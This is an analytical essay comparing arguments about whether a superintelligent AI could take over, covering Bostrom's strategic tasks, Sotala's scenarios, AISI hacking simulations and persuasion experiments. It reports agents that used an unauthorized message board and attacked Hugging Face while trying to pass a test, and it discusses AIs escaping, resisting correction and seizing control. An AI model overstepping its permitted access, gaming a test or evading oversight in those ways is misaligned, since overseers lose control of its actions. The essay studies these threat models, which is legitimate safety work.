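The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that even the leading project would improve itself very quickly. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues against the claim that a self-improving AI would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far surpassed humans. He thinks that such an unusual claim requires strong evidence and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom provides enough.

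One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites economists who found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Another is that performance may grow much more slowly than the resources used to improve it. In chess and Go, for example, steady gains in playing strength have required exponential growth in computing power.

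In Bostrom's terms, Thorstad expects recalcitrance to rise. Suppose that it rises as the square root of intelligence, and that the AI does all the work on itself. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *I* / √*I* = √*I*.

If intelligence starts at 1 and *t* is in years, the solution is *I* = (1 + *t*/2)². The growth rate falls from 100% a year to 10% a year after 18 years, when the AI is a hundred times as intelligent as at the start. With constant recalcitrance, it would have reached that level in 4.6 years. Thorstad would be right that there was no explosion, but the AI might still be dangerous, though people would have had more time to prepare.

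His argument casts doubt on the ability to edit one's own mind, from the substrate list, and on intelligence amplification, from the task list. It weakens the task list more, because Bostrom's takeover scenario relies on intelligence amplification to produce the other five superpowers. The substrate list still offers other advantages, since a mind that cannot improve its own design can still run faster or make copies of itself.

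Copying also gives Thorstad's opponents a partial answer. The chip industry kept doubling chip density by employing many more researchers. A project with digital researchers could add more by copying them, for as long as it had enough hardware. Progress might then stay steady, even if it did not accelerate.

Another answer, from MIRI's earlier reply to Davis, is to drop the idea of a single quantity called intelligence. In the version MIRI preferred, from Chalmers, an AI with greater programming ability creates another with even greater programming ability, and various other reasoning abilities improve along the way. MIRI then asked whether those other abilities would keep up or lag far behind. An AI could become a superb programmer and still know too little psychology to persuade anyone. This version requires explosive growth in fewer abilities, but it makes it more doubtful that one superpower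 would lead to the others.

### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI may come to do many things better than people, but argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this would not automatically make it powerful. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same bodies and brains as people who lived long before industry, but they can change the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such technology, which can increase the power of the people who use it. An AI system's own power would then depend largely on what people allow it to control.

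Narayanan and Kapoor also expect change to be slow. After researchers develop a new method, companies have to build products with it, and their customers have to change how they work. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners first had to reorganize buildings and production around them. They expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They add that defenders can use AI too, for example to find security flaws and fix them before attackers exploit them.

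In 2014, Davis suggested that conventional, well-understood programs should control power grids and nuclear weapons, and that every computer that might try to preserve itself should have an off switch it cannot block.

This objection applies to both lists. Speed and memory do not give a machine access to a power station, and even a brilliant weapon design is useless until someone builds the weapon. The point about defenders applies mainly to hacking and social manipulation. Bostrom's relative standard allows for better defenders, but his list includes no estimate of how good they will be.

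The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that AI systems will have only the access people give them. Companies and regulators can delay adoption, but a system that breaks the rules does not have to wait for them. Nobody authorized the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, or their attack on Hugging Face, although the agents were trying to pass a test, not to seize power. MIRI thought that off switches would not be enough unless researchers also solved "corrigibility", the problem of building systems that do not resist correction.

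Slow adoption could also leave defenders at a disadvantage. A hospital that needs ten years to adopt an AI system for treating patients may be slow to adopt one that protects its computers. An attacker would not have to wait for the hospital to modernize, and might need to find only one flaw.

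## What naming the tasks added to the argument for takeover

Many doubts about a superintelligence's power concern the step from thinking well to gaining control. Bostrom's list of tasks addresses that step more directly than a list of substrate advantages does. We can see how much it helps by writing out the argument for takeover premise by premise, once from each list.

### The argument written twice

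In a 2013 post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, or IEET, the philosopher John Danaher examined what Sotala's survey of digital advantages could support. He gave the name “Decisive Advantage Thesis” to the claim that future AIs could have significant, possibly decisive, advantages over people. He then placed it in an argument that superintelligence would be disastrous, which in slightly simpler words is:

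1. If something is vastly more powerful than people and its goals conflict with theirs, doom is likely to follow.
2. Any AI more intelligent than humans is likely to be vastly more powerful than people.
3. Its goals are likely to conflict with theirs.
4. So if there is an AI more intelligent than humans, doom is likely to follow.

The thesis supports premise 2. Danaher says that an unfriendly AI with no more ability than a person would worry us no more than an unfriendly person does.

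He uses “decisive” in two ways. When he discusses Good's intelligence explosion, a machine has a decisive advantage if it is better than people at all the kinds of thinking needed to design intelligent machines. When he discusses danger, he means a decisive advantage in power. Sotala's survey is mostly evidence for an advantage in thinking. If we use it to fill in the reasoning behind premise 2, the substrate argument for takeover looks like this:

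1. A digital mind could run faster than a brain, remember more, copy itself and edit its own design.
2. A mind with these advantages would become far better than people at thinking.
3. A mind far better than people at thinking could take control of the world. (*The inventory does not support this step.*)
4. Such a mind would probably want control, against human wishes.
5. So a digital mind would probably take over.

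Danaher thought the advantages Sotala described made a reasonably powerful case for the thesis but were not quite enough by themselves, because they must also be “of the right kind” to lead to an intelligence explosion or to doom.

The task argument has its gap in a different place:

1. A digital mind could come to surpass its opponents by a wide margin at strategic tasks such as hacking, persuasion and weapons research. (*The list of tasks does not support this step.*)
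2. A mind that surpassed its opponents at enough of these tasks could take control of the world.
3. Such a mind would probably want control, against human wishes.
4. So a digital mind would probably take over.

The task list gives some support to Premise 2, because Bostrom chose tasks that change who holds power and described a use for each. But the list gives no reason to think that a machine will be good at these tasks. For that, Bostrom relies on the substrate inventory and the prospect of an intelligence explosion. The premise about motive is the same in both arguments, and neither list is evidence for or against it.

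Combining the two arguments narrows the doubtful claim. It is no longer that better thinking would let a machine take over the world, but that it would let the machine surpass its opponents at hacking, persuasion and the other named tasks. A skeptic can accept this for hacking and reject it for persuasion.

Naming the tasks might improve the argument by linking ability to outcome, making it independent of how the system is built, accounting for opponents, allowing several partial routes to power, and producing testable claims. A substrate inventory can do some of these things too.

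### Ability and outcome

Each of Bostrom's tasks has particular uses, whereas a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a brain could spend the extra time on anything, including chess.

Hanson and Sotala also argued from copying to outcomes, but only by bringing in tasks, which were paid work for Hanson and hacking for Sotala. Bostrom's contribution was to bring in tasks systematically. Most of the uses he lists, such as capturing a server or stealing money, are still intermediate steps, far short of control of the world.

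### Independence from design

Sotala had to guess how people would build digital minds. He thought engineers might deliberately make an AGI easy to understand, and that it might even read its own design documents. Companies instead train language models on enormous amounts of text, and no design document explains how the resulting models think. The advantage of editing one's own mind therefore looks different from the one he described. Hacking, however, is the same task whether an upload, a language model or a group of people does it.

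A substrate inventory cannot be as neutral as a task list, because its subject is the substrate. Some entries come close, since anyone with the hardware can copy a program, however its makers produced it. Neutrality is also a weakness, because a list that applies equally to machines, companies and governments gives no reason to expect the machine to win.

### Opponents

Sotala had already compared machines with their human opponents before Bostrom named his tasks, but only by comparing the total optimization power of digital minds with that of humanity. Bostrom's tasks make it possible to say who the opponents are, such as security experts in the case of hacking.

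A substrate inventory can also compare rivals. If one company owns 60% of the world's AI chips and its minds need the same hardware as everyone else's, it can run more minds than all its competitors combined, and an auditor could check this by counting chips. How much this advantage matters depends on the task. The extra minds might write more software than everyone else combined, but they might not keep out an intruder who needs to find only one flaw.

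### Partial routes

Bostrom thought that one large substrate advantage could be enough for superintelligence, so his inventory also offers several routes to it. The tasks are instead routes to power, and a system might follow one of them without being superintelligent.

A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 8* worried about an AI that could only trade shares. If it made trillions of dollars, it could disrupt the economy and give its owners the means to develop more general and powerful AI. Another reader replied that the world would close the stock markets before letting one trader become so dominant, and that buyers would then have to sign paper contracts in person to prove they were not robots.

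A narrow system's opponents know what to shut down. A trading system that could also persuade regulators to keep the markets open would be harder to stop. Bostrom's list helps here because it shows which abilities can substitute for each other. But the more abilities a route to takeover needs, the less it counts as a route for a system with only some of them.

### Does the definition assume its conclusion?

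Bostrom's table lists strategizing as useful for achieving distant goals and overcoming “intelligent opposition”. People who resist a takeover are intelligent opposition, so a system with the strategizing superpower would seem able to take over by definition, and the task argument would be a tautology.

Critics can reply that defining a superpower does not show that any system could have one. Anyone who can lift 500 kilograms can lift 400, but that does not show that anyone can lift 500. If having a superpower includes being able to win, premise 2 of the task argument becomes trivial, and the dispute is then about premise 1, whether any system could gain a superpower. Thorstad's doubts about self-improvement and Hanson's doubts about one project outpacing the rest of the world both bear on that question. Defining superpowers this way therefore does not weaken the critics' case, and defenders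 must meet a very high standard to establish premise 1.

The charge is stronger against someone who changes the meaning of “superpower” partway through the argument. Bostrom writes of excelling at a task, which suggests skill, and a skilled player can lose. A chess grandmaster who starts without her queen and both rooks may lose to a good club player despite being a much better strategist. If a superpower is a skill, premise 1 is easier to believe, but premise 2 then needs an argument about the system's resources and position, and Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is relevant there. If a superpower is the ability to win, premise 2 needs no argument, but premise 1 needs a lot. A defender who offers evidence of skill for premise 1 and then relies on the stronger meaning in premise 2 is arguing in a circle, or close to it.

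The problem of making takeover true by definition mainly affects strategizing. A hacking superpower does not imply takeover by definition, because an AI could outclass every security expert without controlling the world. The substrate argument has the same problem. Premise 2 of Danaher's version is that the AI is likely to be “vastly more powerful than us”, which already includes most of what a skeptic would dispute.

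### Definitions and thresholds

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes being skilled from winning. It defines a system as having advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that give significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. His examples include scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Like Bostrom, Carlsmith chooses tasks by what success at them brings. But he compares the system with the best humans rather than with the rest of civilization, so ten rival companies could all own systems with advanced capability.

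Carlsmith addresses who wins separately, in a later premise that the systems' pursuit of power would grow until it permanently disempowered roughly all of humanity. He gave this a 40% probability if his earlier premises were true. Someone can therefore agree with him that advanced capability is coming and still think people would keep control.

AI companies also set thresholds for particular capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, includes a Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level, the first model to reach it.

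The explanation mentions only what the model can do, not its speed or size. Unlike Bostrom's standard, it does not require the model to outdo other attackers or the world's defenders, though what counts as “well-protected” will presumably change as defenses improve. The resemblance to Bostrom's list doesn't prove that he influenced the framework, since a company with millions of customers would worry anyway about criminals using its model to hack. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

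General scores still have supporters. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes how OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose to limit how far AI may surpass human abilities. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Bostrom's complaint about IQ also applies to perplexity, because nobody can tell from the score which networks a model could break into. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity does not measure gains from step-by-step reasoning.

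But Altman and Brockman argue that even a system with the right goals might escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. A list of tasks could miss this danger if the system's greatest strength were at a task nobody had thought to list. A general score might then give some warning even if the system crossed none of the listed thresholds.

### Tests of hacking

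Substrate claims are easier to test than claims about tasks. An engineer can measure a chip's speed very precisely but learns little from it about takeover. A test of hacking is harder to design but gives better evidence.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. It could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. However, it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the test did not show how well it could attack the industrial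 part.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* followed in May with results for a newer version of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a harder simulation with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

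| When AISI reported | Simulated network | Model | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
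| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Each model made only ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the improvement from three successes to six could easily be chance. The December result is much clearer. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the defenses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

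These results are impressive, but they do not meet Bostrom's relative standard, because AISI's simulations contained no security experts for the models to outdo. In April and May, the attacker started inside the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. AISI also switched off the models' safeguards. A setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, though they still had no passwords.

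In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also warns against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. He adds that it is not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, but notes that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. An attacker without a superpower could still do serious damage to a poorly defended hospital.

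A trend in attackers' skill also can't show whether they are outpacing defenders. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. But attackers could keep improving at this rate without gaining an advantage if defenders with the same models find and fix flaws equally fast. AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulations. This would bring the tests closer to Bostrom's standard, although beating one team on one network would still be far from beating the world's security experts.

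### Tests of persuasion

Tests of persuasion have included strong human competitors. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated it again. The researchers did not tell people which kind of partner they had. They measured persuasion by comparing the change in these people's ratings with the change among others who had chatted about something neutral.

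In the first experiment, 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points on average. The AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more, although the debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a later experiment, professional canvassers did no better than the debaters. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude Opus 4.6 by 21.3 pence.

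The researchers then looked for the source of the advantage. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had trained for another eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true.

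Naming the task gave the researchers something to measure, and a substrate property, the speed at which a machine can write, largely explained the result. When slowed down, the AI was about as good as a champion debater, which is very good but not superhuman. Someone who had only the list of tasks might have looked for a special talent for manipulation. The inventory of substrate properties would have shown that AI writes quickly, but not that this would help it win arguments.

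A shift of a few points on an opinion scale is small by Bostrom's standard for social manipulation. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, so about half did not. The AI's effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The AI's human rivals also held separate conversations and never argued against it. In an election, a voter would hear from both sides, and both might use the same model. If so, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, much of the power could go to the companies that build and control the models, since they can decide which positions a model will argue for. The AI would have no superpower, because the AI on the other side would be just as persuasive.

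Claude Opus 4.6 was much better at some tasks than others. It was consistently the best persuader in the opinion experiments and raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as the professionals did. In AISI's April results, it completed an average of only 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a network with no defenders. A single intelligence score would not show this difference. Bostrom expected any system with one superpower to have at least fair ability elsewhere. Completing 16 of 32 steps may count as fair, but Opus 4.6 had not come close to a superpower in persuasion.

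### The index of AI research

The available evidence on intelligence amplification comes from a developer's own records. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which the research group Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement. At AL4, AI “leads”, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

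Anthropic put 26% of its AI research at automation level AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but none of it reached AL5. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal records such as Slack messages and sorted them into 542 categories, some broader than others. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude then rated how automated it was. Claude was therefore rating its own contribution, and outsiders could not check the underlying records.

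Even if the ratings are right, the index measures who does the work, not how fast it goes. Suppose the 26% represented 26% of the time a project takes, the tasks had to be done one after another, and Claude did its share instantly. The project would then take 74% as long as before, making it about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because a company may hand tasks to a model that does them no faster than its staff did.

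The index also leaves out rivals. If OpenAI and Google also each had an AI that led 26% of their research, the index would be equally high at all three companies, and none of them would have the intelligence amplification superpower.

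## What the list of tasks leaves implicit

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a medical student says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. This is true, but it only restates that opium puts people to sleep. Saying that an AI could break into every bank because it has a hacking superpower is circular in the same way.

The claim that a superintelligence could hack computer systems explains its advantage only once we know how it learned to hack, how long an attack takes, how much computing power the attack uses, whether one system or thousands of copies would carry it out, and what they would need from people. Bostrom discusses some of these questions elsewhere in his book, but his table lists only the skills each task involves and what success could be used for.

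### What each task needs

For each of Bostrom's six tasks, the table below lists the substrate properties that would help most and what a machine would have to get from outside. Bostrom gives no such breakdown, so the entries are this report's own analysis.

| Task | Substrate properties it relies on | Outside inputs it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Editing, speed, copies | Experiments, and money for the computers that run them |
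| Strategizing | Speed, memory | Data about opponents, some of it secret |
| Social manipulation | Speed, copies, memory, shared goals | Data about people, access to them, and their trust |
| Hacking | Speed, copies, memory | Access to a network and data about its software |
| Technology research | Speed, copies, memory | Experiments, access to laboratories, and money |
| Economic productivity | Speed, copies, shared goals | Access to markets, customers' trust, and some money to start with |

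Shared goals help wherever many copies work together. They matter most for social manipulation and economic productivity, because copies that deal with different people must not contradict each other's promises and stories.

Success at one task can supply much of what the others need, which is how a machine with one superpower could gain the rest. But a machine with no money, access or trust could not begin, so someone has to give it some first. Its developer usually does, by running it on expensive computers and connecting it to a network.

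Experiments are an exception because, although a machine could buy a laboratory or steal other people's results, it cannot steal the result of an experiment that no one has done.

### Where the skill comes from

Sotala noted in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening* that discussions of superintelligence often leave open how a machine would achieve it. He gave a fuller answer in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), where he treats skill as the ability to predict which actions will best further one's goals and looks at how human experts acquire it.

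Experts build mental representations, which let them recognize a situation and know what to expect and what to do. The psychologist Gary Klein describes a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a small fire. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about. He could not explain his decision at the time and attributed it to extrasensory perception, but he had noticed that the fire did not behave like the kitchen fires he knew.

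People develop such representations by practicing and finding out how well they did. Without feedback, they may repeat the same mistakes for years. Sotala reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau in which experts in weather forecasting, chess and accounting perform well, while expert intelligence analysts, stock brokers and parole officers perform badly. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right, but an intelligence analyst may face a new kind of question each time and never learn the answer.

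Bostrom's tasks differ in the same way. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, and a machine can practice on copies of the target software. Strategizing is closer to the analyst's job. A plan for gaining power may take years to play out no matter how fast the planner thinks, and if it succeeds, it may be hard to tell whether the plan was good or the planner was lucky.

Some things may also be impossible to predict far ahead, however much practice a machine has had, because small errors in measurement grow over time. If the errors double every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by only about 20 days, since a thousand is roughly ten doublings. Critics of fast takeoffs have used this kind of argument to suggest that more intelligence brings little benefit beyond a certain point. Sotala accepts that there are limits but sees no reason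 to think people are close to them.

His best evidence is the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Its best participants, the “superforecasters”, predicted political events such as missile launches and changes of government, mostly without special knowledge of the subject. Tetlock measured accuracy with the Brier score, on which 0 is perfect and 0.5 is what a forecaster gets by always answering 50%. At the end of the first year, the superforecasters scored 0.25, equivalent to always giving the correct answer a probability of about 65%, and the other participants scored 0.37, equivalent to about 57%. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, equivalent to about 81%. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

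People can improve at political forecasting, at least for events within a year or so, but accuracy falls toward chance for events three to five years away. The skill would therefore be more useful to a machine planning a takeover within months than to one planning over a decade.

Sotala connects forecasting with substrate properties. According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually contain no more than about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory is small. A machine with a larger working memory could consider more causes together and investigate several in parallel, with one process keeping track of the whole question. Teams of forecasters did better than individuals in Tetlock's contest, although their members had to read much of the same material and could share what they knew only by writing it down. The list of tasks lacks this kind of explanation for why a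 machine might become good at strategizing. Sotala does not claim to know how large the advantage would be.

He thought a superintelligence might adapt to events faster than its opponents, as a good chess player does without having planned the whole game. He did not expect it to work out a complete plan for conquering the world in advance. If it does adapt this way, much of strategizing depends on speed, as long as the machine is waiting for its opponents to move.

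A machine could also learn some skills with little contact with the world. Chess players learn more from trying to predict the moves in published games than from playing, and they can check each prediction against the move that was played. A machine could do the same with recorded conversations, scientific papers and software. Sotala thought that hacking and mathematics could be learned largely this way, while physics would probably need new experiments. He guessed that the easily learned fields alone might make a machine powerful enough.

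The success of recent models in simulated hacking fits his expectation. For social manipulation, recorded conversations are weaker evidence than he suggests, because they show how people responded to one another, not how they would respond to a machine trying to change their minds. A machine could learn to predict arguments very well and still have to try its own methods on real people.

Sotala also argues that more intelligence keeps helping, at least within the human range. He cites a long-running American study of people who were in about the top 1% for ability when young. Of the top quarter of this group, 32% earned a doctorate and 3% got tenure at one of the 50 leading US universities. Of the bottom quarter, 20% earned a doctorate and 0.4% got tenure at one of these universities. But tenured jobs are limited, so part of the difference may come from being better than other applicants.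 We also can't tell from these figures whether the benefits continue far beyond the human range.

### How long the work takes

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks, of which 90 go to thinking and 10 to physical experiments. A digital mind does the thinking 1,000 times faster, but the experiments take as long as before. By Amdahl's law, the project now takes

90 ÷ 1,000 + 10 = 10.09 weeks,

which is about 9.9 times faster. If the project had been half thinking and half experiment, it would take

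50 ÷ 1,000 + 50 = 50.05 weeks,

which is only about twice as fast.

In the first project, thinking a million times faster would save only about 15 more hours. Doing half as many experiments would save five weeks and make the whole project nearly 20 times faster than originally. A mind that thinks quickly has more time to choose its experiments well, so speed might help here too. But how many experiments it can skip depends on how well it understands the subject.

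The other tasks involve waiting for different things. Someone who wants to win over a minister has to wait for the minister to answer, and a business has to wait for customers and deliveries. A hacker mostly waits for other computers. The same increase in speed therefore helps much more with hacking than with persuasion, although each is a single entry on Bostrom's list.

Computing power matters as much as time. Two AIs might excel equally at designing drugs, but one might need ten chips to run and the other 100,000. A company with a million chips could run 100,000 copies of the first AI but only ten of the second, so only the first could take over most of the world's drug research.

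### Whether many copies count as one agent

Suppose a laboratory runs 100,000 copies of an AI, which together do 60% of the world's AI research. If the copies count as one agent, that agent does more than everyone else combined and has the intelligence amplification superpower. If each copy counts separately, each does 0.0006% of the research and has no superpower, even though the copies are just as skilled and as fast.

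For questions about takeover, a sensible test is whether the copies would act together when someone opposes them. Shared goals and reliable communication matter more for this than having the same weights. The same weights are not enough, since rival companies could use copies of the same model against each other, and they aren't necessary, since an army can act together although its soldiers have different brains. Karnofsky assumed that his copies would coordinate, but hundreds of the agents on OpenAI's unauthorized message board did not join the attack on Hugging Face.

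The number of agents also affects when an AI would act. Bostrom's AI can wait until it is confident of winning, because it has no equals. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, pointed out that an AI with rivals may do better to act early. For example, an AI might have a 10% chance of taking over today and a 60% chance if it prepares for another year. But if there is a 90% chance that a rival will act first and shut it out, waiting gives it only

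0.1 × 0.6 = 6%.

The AI would then do better to try now, even though it would probably fail. Sotala adds that such an AI may not want to take over the world, and might only be trying to gain more freedom of action and protect itself from stronger AIs.

An AI that tried and failed to take control of the world could still kill a great many people. Sotala therefore introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead big enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society. He defines catastrophic as serious harm on a global scale with at least ten million deaths. An AI could gain such an advantage without a superpower, and long before it could control the world.

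### Combining the two lists

Sotala's 2018 work on AI risk also includes both substrate properties and strategic tasks in the same set of scenarios. He calls abilities sufficient for a takeover or catastrophe "crucial capabilities". An AI might have these and be mediocre at everything else. In his book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, he says they could emerge at any point between today's specialized systems and full superintelligence.

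He concentrates on three of them, social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and says there are no doubt others. How good an AI has to be at any of them depends on the defenses it faces. In some positions it would need no special skill, since anyone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence.

People might also give an AI the access, money and trust that it needs. Sotala lists several reasons why its makers might release it voluntarily:

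- they expect to profit, or fear falling behind competitors
- they are criminals or terrorists
- they have ethical or philosophical reasons
- they are confident that the AI is safe
- they are desperate, for example because they are close to death

An AI might even be in control without being released. If a company's AI adviser had never been wrong, managers might be afraid of losing their jobs if they ignored its advice.

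The next table gives Sotala's four example scenarios. In the last one, Google gradually comes to follow an AI adviser that makes the company more and more powerful.

| Scenario | Strategic advantage | Where the AI's power comes from | How it becomes free to act | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic takeover | Decisive | Intelligence explosion | It escapes | One |
| Gradual takeover | Major | People hand over more and more decisions | Its owners release it for economic reasons | Several |
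| Wars of the desperate AIs | Major | Crucial capabilities | They escape | Several |
| A company's adviser | Decisive | Crucial capabilities | It stays confined but is effectively in control | One |

His full list of possible sources of power includes hardware overhang and a speed explosion, which are about the substrate, and hacking and manipulation, which are tasks. He also specifies how many AIs there are and how they come to act freely, which Bostrom's six tasks leave unspecified.

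Sotala does not estimate how likely the combinations are or how much of a substrate advantage would produce a given crucial capability. He suggests that researchers could study what level of each capability would be dangerous, and warns that the answer will depend heavily on the circumstances. Having several scenarios makes it harder to dismiss the danger by finding a flaw in one, but each still needs its own evidence.

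### From AI research to other skills

In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI becomes very good at AI research and then uses this skill to become good at everything else. Forecasters who try to quantify such a scenario have to say how skill at AI research leads to the other skills.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, divides the process into milestones. The December update of its *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines them as follows.

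| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can do all the coding for a project to build AGI, replacing its entire coding staff |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can fully automate AI research and development, making human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Is further above the project's best human researcher than that person is above its median researcher, by a factor of two |
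| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI | Is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial Superintelligence | Is further above the best humans than they are above the median professional, by a factor of two, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

These definitions are mainly about skill, but the first two also imply requirements for speed and number of copies. A brilliant program could not replace a project's programmers if it took a month to write each line of code, or if it were so expensive that the project could afford only one copy. To replace the whole staff, the AI must do all of their work on the computers the project has.

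The first three milestones belong to Bostrom's task of intelligence amplification, and the last two cover almost every kind of mental work. The forecasters describe their translation from AI research skill to general skill as "very rough". That translation is the step in which Bostrom's AI acquires the other superpowers, so their model gives little independent support for that step.

Still, better AI research should help with other tasks to some extent. A method that lets a machine learn more from the same data could make it better at hacking, persuasion and business, just as people who learn quickly tend to do well in many subjects. But if Sotala is right about feedback, a better learner will improve quickly at tasks where it can check its answers, and more slowly at long-range strategy, where outcomes are rare and ambiguous.

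Even AI research takes more than one skill. The forecasters separate coding from "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Better coding lets a project set up experiments faster, while better taste lets it learn more from each one. In their model, further improvements in coding help less and less because the project runs short of computing power for experiments. This is similar to the research project in which thinking is 1,000 times faster but the laboratory work still takes ten weeks.

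How quickly AIs gain research taste has by far the largest effect on how long the model's takeoff lasts. Two of the forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, disagree about this rate. Kokotajlo's median for the number that measures it is 3.0, and Lifland's is 2.1. According to AI Futures Project, putting Lifland's number into Kokotajlo's version of the model, with nothing else changed, lengthens the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence from one year to 1.75 years.

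Lifland gives a 30% chance that this part of the process takes less than a year and a 60% chance that it takes less than three. In some of the model's simulations, AI reaches superintelligence within months of full research automation. In others, the rapid progress ends before then, and further progress needs more computing power. Kokotajlo says he trusts the model less on the speed of takeoff than on the date when AI will automate coding, and that he does not trust it much on the date either.

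### What limits the feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) breaks down intelligence amplification differently. AI could improve AI software, design better chips, or build and run the factories that make chips. Each could form a feedback loop, with the improved AI making the next improvement, but the loops run at very different speeds.

New software can be useful as soon as the developer has trained a model with it. Training took about three months for the most advanced models in early 2025, and smaller changes to an existing model take less time. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but factories may need about a year to make as many chips as are already in use. Building a new factory takes years.

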